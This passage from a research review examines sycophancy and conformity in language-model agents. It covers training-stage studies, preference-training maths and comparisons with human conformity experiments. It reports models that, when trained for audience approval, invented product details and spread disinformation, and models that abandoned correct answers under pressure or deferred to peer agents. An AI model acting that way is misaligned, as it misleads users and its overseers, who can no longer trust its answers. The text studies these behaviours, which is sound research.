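| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Falsehood became more common in five of the six cases. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. In a post about a bombing, it gave the death toll as 80, where the article said at least 78. The sixth case was Llama on social media, which became more popular and more accurate. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also increased in both models.

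The paper's headline figures make the trade-off look larger and tidier than it is. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. Two of the three headline comparisons also combine different training runs. For sales, the paper pairs a 6.3-point gain from the simpler training method with a 14.0% rise in misrepresentation from text feedback. For elections, the gain comes from Llama and the rise in disinformation from Qwen.

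Most of the gain in sales must also have come from changes other than deception, such as livelier wording. Llama won 55.9% of choices with text feedback, but only 2.6% of its pitches contained a misrepresentation. The falsehoods look like a by-product of learning to sell, but they would still matter to a company that sends out millions of pitches.

The simulated customers were a reasonable guide to real ones in the one case El and Zou checked. People preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). El and Zou did not run the same check for campaign statements or social media posts, where the harms were more common.

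It is also uncertain how much of the increase comes from seeking approval, because the main comparison is with models that had no further training, and further training can itself make a model less truthful. When Brach and colleagues trained a larger Qwen model on Moltbook posts, its score on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness fell from 36.6% to 18.7%. But training on the same amount of Reddit text lowered it to 21.4%, so most of the drop was not specific to agents' posts. A similar control for El and Zou's experiment would train a model on versions picked at random. If its falsehoods increased just as much, the audience's preferences would not explain the increase.

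## Where the behaviour comes from: training text, preference training and prompts

An agent that drops its answer when a colleague objects may be copying how people behave in text, or later training may have taught it to agree. It may also have practised working with other agents, or be responding to a hint in the prompt. These explanations make different predictions:

| Possible cause | When the behaviour should appear | What else to expect |
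|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | Before any later training | Strongest in familiar roles and settings |
| Preference training | During or after that training | Agreement with anyone, on any subject |
| Training to work with other agents | Only in models with such training | More cooperation with agents than with strangers or users |
| Cues in the prompt | At any stage | Disappears when the wording is neutral |

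Researchers compare the effects of training text and preference training by running the same test on copies of a model saved at successive stages of training. A base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example replies, and preference training makes the replies that raters prefer more likely than those they reject. Few developers release copies from every stage, so most of the evidence comes from small open models. Most of it also concerns sycophancy towards users (agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy) rather than behaviour among agents.

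### How preference training could produce agreement

Preference training became the usual explanation for sycophancy after Sharma and colleagues published *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). As Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) recount in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, that study found sycophancy in many public assistants. It also found that people, and the models trained to predict their preferences, often favoured well-written sycophantic replies.

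In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show how such a bias would affect a model. In an idealised version of preference training, each reply's probability changes as follows:

new probability = base probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

The reward is the reply's score, β sets how strongly training favours high scores, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a base model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time. If agreeing replies score one point higher than corrections and β is 1, the rate rises to about 40%. If corrections score one point higher, it falls to about 8%. If the base model never agreed, training would not make it agree, however large the reward. So in this account preference training amplifies a tendency the model already has, and the first two explanations in the table could both be right.

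### Sycophancy at successive stages

Yang and colleagues tested three small models whose developers had released copies from every stage of training. They measured how often a model gave up a correct answer under pressure, sided with the user's opinion when offered two options, and validated people who asked for advice or avoided challenging them. The table gives the scores in per cent.

| Behaviour | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
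|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Indulges people seeking advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
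| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised only four of the nine scores, by 4.2 points on average. The largest increases came earlier, on the advice test, where scores rose by 27 to 35 points between the base model and the end of supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy.

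OLMo 3 had reportedly reached 85% of its final score for siding with users by the end of supervised fine-tuning. That figure understates the effect of later stages, because a score of 50% on the test is neutral. Measured from 50%, the share is about 68%. Most of the remaining rise came from the last stage, which trained the model on tasks with checkable answers and used no preference data.

Preference training may also have had an indirect effect, because more advanced models that had already been through it wrote many of the example replies used in supervised fine-tuning.

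Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of preference training more directly in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked OLMo 3 7B 1,000 questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged it with messages such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". It gave in to 12% of the challenges before preference training and 32% afterwards.

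In about half of the preference data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred reply, and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected reply. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to a challenge. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on these pairs alone, it gave in 35% of the time. When they trained it with the preferred and rejected replies swapped, the rate was 0.6%. Since only the labels had changed, preference training must have caused the difference.

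Only 11 of about 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed a model abandoning a correct answer, so the model did not learn this from examples of giving in. It seems to have picked up a general difference between the two writers. This differs somewhat from the process Sharma and colleagues described, because no rater had to reward flattery.

Preference training does not always have this effect. Tülu 3's rate fell slightly after training on its developers' own preference data, but more than doubled when Blank and colleagues retrained it on replies from the two Qwen models. The size of the effect also depends on the test. In Yang and colleagues' test of how often models give up correct answers, preference training raised OLMo 3's rate by only 3.3 points.

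### Trusting a source and giving in to an objection

Some of the disagreement comes from treating two behaviours as one. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 copies from five model families by either placing a claim about the answer before a question or objecting after the model had answered.

How firmly a model holds an answer can be measured separately from how much a claim moves it. The model's lead is the natural logarithm of the probability of its own answer divided by the probability of the suggested one. The push is how much the claim reduces this lead, and the model can switch to the suggestion only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggestion 10%, for a lead of about 2.1. A push of 2.5 changes the answer. If later training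 makes the probabilities 98% and 0.5%, the lead is about 5.3, and the same push does not change the answer. The model looks more independent after this training, although the claim influenced it just as much.

Every base model already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who was usually wrong. Yao and colleagues compared ten pairs of claims across five model families and four sets of questions, and the base and released models ranked the claims in a pair the same way in 196 of 200 cases. Mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of a professor's claim, so not all of the effect came from trust.

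The tendency to give in to an objection mostly appeared after pretraining. When the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models usually kept their answers. Released models gave up more than half of their least firmly held correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their most firmly held ones. The tendency was already present after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then increased it in OLMo 2 and reduced it in Tülu 3.

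These results make it plausible that deference to expert titles comes from human text, while giving in to a colleague's objection comes from later training. But a user's objection may not have the same effect as another agent's. Yao and colleagues also tested only models that answered with a single letter, without reasoning first.

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes a larger role to later training. Four of its five base models made at most 4% as many switches from a correct answer to a misleading suggestion as their released versions did. These are counts, not rates, so a base model that answered fewer questions correctly also had fewer chances to switch.

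The fifth base model, Qwen2.5-7B, switched about 1.5 times as often as its released version. This may be because its developers had used earlier assistant models to filter its training text and write some of it. If so, a behaviour found in a base model did not necessarily come from human writing.

### Rank before and after preference training

Vijjini and colleagues made the closest comparison for agents of unequal rank. They repeated their conversations with versions of Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 32B from before and after preference training. The table shows the status effect in percentage points.

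| Model | Persuasion, before | Persuasion, after | Unsafe requests, before | Unsafe requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 2.7 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

None of the changes was significant, and Vijjini and colleagues conclude that the effects come mainly from pretraining and the conversation itself. But both earlier versions had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison cannot show whether a base model would behave the same way. Yao and colleagues' results indirectly support the conclusion, although a professor's expertise differs from a manager's rank.

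The comparison could also have missed a small effect. Vijjini and colleagues report Qwen2.5-7B's status effect on unsafe requests as 3.4 points in their main results and 1.8 in their comparison of model sizes. That 1.6-point discrepancy is twice the largest change in the table.

Imitation explains the results for model size less well. The status effect on persuasion was smaller in the larger Llama and Qwen models, and it also fell from 4.1 points to 3.3 between two Mistral models. Larger models are generally better at predicting human text, so imitation alone should not make them less sensitive to rank. They may be better at judging an argument on its merits, or their later training may have differed.

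### Looking for two kinds of conformity inside a model

Bito and colleagues examined the internal workings of Llama-3.1-70B to see whether informational and normative conformity have separate mechanisms. A model processes text in a series of layers, and its activations at each layer form a list of numbers, called a vector. The researchers recorded these vectors just before the model wrote its vote, once with a named ballot and once with a secret one, then subtracted one from the other to measure how naming the ballot shifted the activations. They calculated a second difference between cases where the model's colleagues had seen the room and cases where they had not.

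Bito and colleagues compared the two differences using cosine similarity, which is 1 when vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The similarity was negative up to about the 25th layer and rose quickly in the last five layers. They attribute this rise to the two processes ending in the same kind of output.

The analysis shows that the two changes to the prompt affected the model differently, but not that there are two mechanisms of conformity. One change concerned ballots and the other walls and lighting, and they appeared in different parts of the prompt, so they would probably have produced different activations even if the model had never conformed. Repeating the analysis with colleagues who already agree with the model would test this, because the model would have nobody to conform to. If the vectors looked the same as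 before, they would reflect the wording rather than conformity.

A stronger test is to change the activations and check whether the behaviour changes. Gupta and colleagues calculated the average difference between a model's activations when it followed a misleading cue and when it resisted. Subtracting this difference while the model answered restored the correct answer in 7% to 20% of the cases where it had followed the cue. Subtracting a random vector did so in less than 5%. The equivalent test for Bito and colleagues' model would be to subtract the named-ballot vector. If there are two mechanisms, the model should stop responding to the named ballot but still follow well-informed colleagues.

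Some behavioural evidence also suggests that the plausibility of a group's answer matters more than the size of the group. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), models readily followed a group towards an answer close to their own, but hardly ever towards a distant one. Ten peers often had no more influence than five. This fits informational conformity. However, the study didn't vary whether anyone would see the model's choice, only the answers, so it provides little evidence about whether models conform to fit in.

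### How much the prompt explains

Prompts don't fully explain the behaviour, since Soffer and colleagues' models still conformed when the prompt only listed the peers' answers. But wording can greatly change the size of an effect. In *Bias Cascade* (2026), whether simulations reproduced known human effects depended on the model and on small changes to the role instructions. Neither the number of agents nor historical material about the classic studies made a significant difference. The models may already have known that material, so they could still have been imitating textbooks.

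*The PIMMUR Principles* rated the prompts as free of steering in 59.4% of studies on conformity and peer influence, but in only 5.9% of those on persuasion and debate. These ratings came from language models, which often disagreed with one another.

Imitation explains behaviour that varies with the social setting more easily than a general habit of agreeing does. In YS's groups, conformity averaged 96% in scenarios about social relationships, 90% in workplaces and 78% in politics. People, too, may be more careful with friends and colleagues than in political arguments. However, each scenario described the pressure to agree differently, so the prompts could also have caused the differences.

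### Whether newer models agree less

The 22-model benchmark that Wang cites suggests a large improvement, and the GPT-6 and Claude models in Wang's audit task rarely lowered a correct estimate. But Blank and colleagues found that the larger and more capable of ten open models often gave in more, and the final versions of Yang and colleagues' three models still gave up correct answers in 43% to 68% of cases.

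A lower rate of changed answers also doesn't prove that a model gives less weight to what others say. The model may instead be more confident in its own answers, which would also make it harder to correct when it is wrong. Measuring how far others' statements shift the model's probabilities, as well as how often its answers change, would distinguish the two explanations, but many commercial developers don't provide access to those probabilities.

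### Causes that remain confounded

Preference training can clearly make a model more likely to give in, but models rank sources by credibility even before this training. It is much less certain how either finding applies to groups of agents, because none of these studies tested how the same model responds to a majority of peers at every stage of its training. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) suggests that rewarding cooperation with users may also teach models to defer to groups, but offers this only as a plausible mechanism.

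There is even less evidence that these behaviours come from training agents to work together. A researcher's remark to Wijk and colleagues suggests that such training could explain why agents on the July message board acted on one another's requests. The investigators did not examine this because it was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI.

A developer could test this explanation by training two copies of a model that differ only in whether they practise collaboration, then giving both the same message board. Some agents would get tasks in which helping others brings them no benefit. If only the copy that had practised collaboration still helped in those tasks, collaboration training would be the likely cause.

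## How closely agents match human patterns

Even when agents have learned a behaviour from human writing, it may differ a great deal from the human version. A comparison can test four things:

- Direction: does the same change push agents and people the same way?
- Size: is the effect about as large?
- Conditions: do the same circumstances strengthen or weaken it?
- Cause: does it come about for the same reason?

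People and models both follow a wrong majority more often when it comes from their own group, but the models differ from people in other ways. When Abrams and colleagues' students answered aloud, the gap was 50 percentage points, compared with 9 among the models that Soffer and colleagues tested. A correct ally makes conformity rare in people, whereas an ally from the other group made the models more likely to repeat their own group's mistake. The cause is probably different too. The students' gap nearly closed when they wrote their answers privately, so it depended largely on who would hear them. The group labels affected the models even though the prompts didn't mention an audience.

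Comparing the models' gap between in-group and out-group influence with the human gap is only as reliable as the human figure used. In the brain-imaging study of dot estimates, the human gap was about 2 points, which makes the models' gap too large rather than too small.

### Human and agent findings side by side

| Behaviour | People | Agents | Agent study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a unanimous wrong majority | 37% of answers in Asch's experiment, 25% on average in 44 close replications | 13.3% | Soffer and colleagues |
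| Following a wrong majority from one's own group, or from another | 58% and 8%, answering aloud | 16.7% and 7.6% | Soffer and colleagues |
| Conformity once one ally gives the right answer | Falls from 32% to 5.5% | 13.3% without an ally, 14.1% with one | Soffer and colleagues |
| Adapting one's language to a partner of different rank | Juniors adapt more | No significant difference between ranks | Vijjini and colleagues |
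| Using a known expert | Teams match the expert | Errors 59% to 82% above the expert's in three ranking tasks | Pappu and colleagues |
| Auditors under pressure without new evidence | Yield to superiors and, up to a limit, to clients | Almost never lower an estimate for the client; two of nine models usually do so for the partner | Wang |
| Returning contact on a forum | 30% to 70% of links on some networks | 19.7% on Moltbook, and less by other counts | Holtz |

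Only the first two rows clearly pass the test of direction. In the audit task, hints of a promotion or a job made the agents yield less, whereas career and financial incentives mostly move human auditors towards the client's position. Wang cites a study in which human auditors reacted as the agents did, proposing larger corrections when they felt intense pressure from a client, but it took much less to produce this reaction in the agents.

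The forum row shows that a resemblance can depend on what a researcher measures. Moltbook's reply network resembles human networks in having short paths between members. Holtz found that connected agents were an average of 2.9 steps apart, slightly closer than people were on Facebook in the early 2010s. But short paths also occur in networks that have nothing to do with social life, and Moltbook's conversations looked much less human. In the site's first days, no chain of replies went more than five levels deep, while developed discussions on Reddit commonly reach ten.

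In most rows of the table, people and agents did different tasks, so those rows are a poor guide to how effect sizes compare between the two. Giving people and agents the same task makes for a fairer comparison.

### The same task for people and agents

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) starts from recorded discussions of the Wason card task, a logic puzzle in which people see several cards and choose which to turn over to check a rule such as "a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other". The right choice is every vowel and every odd number, and most people get it wrong.

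Shao had agents replay 100 of these discussions. Each agent started with the answer one real participant had given before the discussion, but saw nothing of what people said during it. In the main runs, the agents used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, either in its ordinary chat mode or in a mode that reasons before answering.

How often the human groups reached full agreement depends heavily on whether silent participants are counted. About a fifth of the participants never posted a message, and the records keep their last known choice. Full agreement occurred in 24% of groups when those participants are included and 57% when they are left out. Agents hardly ever stayed silent (0.2%), so the fairest comparison uses the 45 human groups in which everyone posted. Of these, 51.1% reached full agreement, compared with 85.2% of the chat groups and 95.6% of the reasoning groups. Shao chose this comparison after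 seeing the results, which is a weakness, but a second method based on the answers people submitted gave nearly identical gaps. Shao also replayed the discussions with a different model, Qwen3-14B, whose groups reached full agreement 65.7% of the time, compared with 24% for the human groups when silent participants are included.

Telling the agents to stay in role helped somewhat, lowering agreement in the chat groups from 98.7% to 81.7%. Reminding them of their starting answer on every turn brought no further improvement.

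Shao also tested what caused the agreement by hiding the agents' messages from one another. Agreement among the chat agents fell from 87% to 31%, so most of it came from reading each other's messages. Among the reasoning agents it fell only from 100% to 91%. They agreed mostly because copies of one model had solved the same puzzle in the same way, rather than by persuading one another as a group of people might.

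Agents could agree and still be wrong. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 98.7% of the reasoning groups still agreed, but the share of groups that agreed on a wrong answer rose from 12% to 74%.

There may be no single correction factor for agents' excess agreement. In a small extra study, Shao replayed classroom discussions about the ethics of using AI in hiring, a question with no right answer, and the agents converged less than the students had. The study covered only five groups, so it is weak evidence that the error changes direction with the task.

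In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) made a similar comparison with the number-guessing game that Riedl used, in which the players' guesses have to add up to a hidden target. They used the same group sizes (2 to 17 players) and targets as an earlier experiment with people, and allowed 15 rounds per game.

Some models took about as many rounds as people to solve the game. When groups of four to seven were told how far off their total was, people needed 8.7 rounds on average and DeepSeek-V3.1 needed 8.4, with unsolved games counted as 15. But some people kept the same number for a whole game, leaving the others to adjust, and no agent did this in any condition. The share of people who did was 12% in groups of four to seven and 19% in the largest groups.

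The agents also overreacted to errors. Maini and colleagues plotted each group's correction against its last error. On this plot, a slope of −1 means the group corrects its error exactly. The average slope was −0.77 for people and −1.39 for agents. At these averages, if the total is 20 too high, people lower it by about 15 and are still about 5 too high. Agents lower it by about 28, which leaves them about 8 too low, and they have to raise it again.

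Conditions that help people did not reliably help the agents. In groups of two or three, people solved the game in 9.3 rounds when told only "too high" or "too low", and in 4.3 when also told by how much. Llama 3.3 with step-by-step reasoning took 10.3 rounds with the extra information, compared with 7.2 without it. People also improved from one game to the next, while most of the models did not. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better. Maini and colleagues got a small Qwen model to keep its number more often, as people do, by rewarding it for doing so, but this does not show that the behaviour has the same cause in the model as in people.

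Mixed groups of people and agents can reach similar levels of agreement in different ways. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), participants repeatedly described abstract shapes to one another in groups where agents made up anywhere from none to three-quarters of the members. Members' descriptions ended up about equally similar in groups with few agents and groups with many. When agents were few, they seemed to adopt people's way of describing the shapes more than people adopted theirs, but with only three agents in that condition, the difference was not statistically significant.

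Some researchers have stopped using simulated discussion for now. In *To Mask or to Mirror* (2025), 748 people in 187 groups did the lost-at-sea task that Pappu and colleagues gave to agents. Models then read the human transcripts and evaluated each group's members instead of holding their own discussions, partly because discussions that models wrote in early trials developed in ways that never occurred in the human data.

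### Why a matching average is weak evidence

Two hypothetical committees each have ten members who, as in the example of preference falsification, object only after enough others have. In the first, one member needs no others to object first, another needs one, and so on up to nine. In the second, five members need four others and five need five. The average is 4.5 in both, but all ten members of the first committee end up objecting, while nobody in the second starts.

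A simulation could reproduce average human behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about what the group does. Variation between individuals matters especially when the outcome depends on a few unusual members, such as a lone dissenter, an early leader or a player who refuses to move.

Models tend to vary less than people do. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, describe a game in which two players each choose a number from 11 to 20. Each player gets as many points as the number they chose, plus 20 more if it is exactly one less than the other player's. Someone who expects 20 should choose 19, someone who expects 19 should choose 18, and so on. People's choices range widely, with a median of 17, but models nearly always choose 19 or 20. A simulated population would therefore include almost no one who reasons more than one step ahead.

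*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) calls this the "average persona" problem and argues that it limits the conclusions that simulations can support. Shao's groups also showed this problem. The chat groups averaged 0.94 on an index of concentration that equals 1 when everyone in a group ends with the same answer, while the human groups averaged 0.62.

Anthis and colleagues trace the lack of variety to both stages of training, since predicting the next word and pleasing users each favour typical answers. They suggest giving the model much richer material about each person, such as a long interview, because a bare list of demographic traits can produce stereotypes. Another option is to ask the model to forecast the whole range of answers, as an expert would, instead of playing one person at a time. So far this has worked poorly, and one study they cite found the forecasts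 "wildly inaccurate".

### The dispute over simulated participants

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and some are impossible, so a simulation that reliably predicted human behaviour would be very useful. Anthis and colleagues argue that such simulations are achievable. They identify five problems, all of which they consider tractable: too little variety, bias in how models portray particular groups, sycophancy, human-like results produced by non-human mechanisms, and failure in unfamiliar settings.

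Their strongest evidence is a test on 70 experiments with representative samples of Americans, in which GPT-4's predicted effects correlated at 0.91 with the real ones after adjustment for measurement error. That corresponds to about 83% of the variation, not the 91% that Anthis and colleagues give. More importantly, ordinary people who guessed the same results reached 0.84, so many of the effects were evidently easy to foresee. A researcher would most want help with the effects that people found hard to predict, but as Anthis and colleagues point out, GPT-4's performance on those was not reported.

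In another study they cite, agents built from long interviews with 1,052 people predicted those people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people's own answers from two weeks earlier did. But both results concern individuals answering questions alone. Shao's agents also started from real people's answers, and they went wrong once they began to talk.

The critics come mainly from agent-based modelling, which has simulated societies since the 1970s using agents that follow simple rules. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, write that many social scientists lost interest in the field because the agents were too simple to be convincing and modellers could adjust them to produce almost any pattern. Reproducing a pattern also proves little about its cause, because different mechanisms can produce the same one. Language models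 make the agents more convincing, but they also make a simulation's behaviour harder to explain.

The published version of the review, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, covers 35 studies. In 22 of them, the main evidence came from subjective checks, such as asking raters whether the agents seemed believable or noting a resemblance to a familiar social pattern. Fifteen of those 22 used no other kind of check. Most studies reported a single run, partly because of cost. At mid-2025 prices, a run with 100 agents cost about $5 on OpenAI's cheapest model, but varying two settings properly would take a thousand runs.

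Larooij and Törnberg argue that even careful comparisons often test the wrong thing. If a simulation is meant to show how a feed algorithm affects people, it should reproduce how they share posts, and a realistic writing style is irrelevant. They also warn that an apparent discovery may only repeat published findings, because models are trained on the research literature. One person did all the coding for their review, and its search ended in March 2025, before the matched experiments by Shao and by Maini and colleagues. The review fairly describes the field's early habits, and those experiments are the kind of test Larooij and Törnberg called for.

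Other writers take positions in between. *llms as behavioral study participants* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, warns that there is "lots of room for overinterpreting noise" but considers predicting behaviour valuable enough to justify developing a rigorous method. In *Invasion of the Mind Snatchers*, Verhagen, Wijermans and colleagues (2025) worry about replacing human participants but are interested in using language models productively in social simulation.

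In *Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI*, Törnberg and Uitermark (2026) connect the new enthusiasm for simulation with generative AI to an old hope of finding universal laws of social life, which has returned with each new wave of computational methods. That history is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show whether a particular simulation works.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence based on group experiments in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*. They repeated three foreign-policy experiments from 2022 with GPT-4o agents based on respondents' survey profiles. The first tested whether people take more risks when a choice is described as lives lost instead of lives saved. The second tested whether they see hostile intent behind a harmful event, and the third whether they think less of a proposal because it comes from an adversary. Participants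 decided alone, in groups of equals, or as advisers to a leader who made the final choice.

In all three individual experiments, the effect had the same sign for agents and humans, or was indistinguishable from zero for both. In groups, the effects pointed the same way in five of six comparisons. That is encouraging but not conclusive, since picking each direction by coin toss would produce at least five matches about 11% of the time. GPT-4o may also have learned about these results in training, and psychology textbooks commonly cover the effect of describing a choice as a loss.

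Zhu and colleagues propose using simulations to choose which treatments to test on human groups, and don't claim that the agents can replace people. They also found that adding simulated answers sometimes improved an estimate from an unrepresentative human sample. Simulated answers can therefore contain some information even when the effect sizes estimated from them are wrong.

The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. For now, Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations for pilot and exploratory studies, and Larooij and Törnberg also think they can help generate ideas early on. But Anthis and colleagues expect better models and methods to make complete simulated studies possible, while Larooij and Törnberg doubt that more lifelike agents will make simulations easier to validate. On group behaviour, the matched experiments favour the critics, because the agents failed to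 reproduce human patterns of agreement, silence and variety even when they started with real people's answers or matched people's scores. These experiments covered few tasks and few models, though, so they don't show that the failures are permanent.

### When faithfulness matters

How closely a simulation must match human behaviour depends on what it is for. A researcher choosing which of ten treatments to try first on people may only need the direction of each effect to be right. Forecasting how many juries would deadlock also requires the right size and spread. An untried policy is the hardest case, because there is no human result to check the simulation against. It is also where the causes of the simulated behaviour matter most, since a model that matched past results through causes different from those in people may stop matching as soon as conditions change.

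The safety of agent groups does not depend on how closely they match human patterns. A team of agents that approves faulty code does the same damage whether or not human reviewers would also have approved it. A closer match can even make agents worse at their work, for example if an audit agent gave in to clients as readily as human auditors do.

Developers need to be careful when they borrow remedies from research on people. For example, the ally results in the table suggest that adding a lone dissenter to a team of agents may provide very little protection. The human findings are a good source of ideas to try, but only tests on agents can show which ones work.
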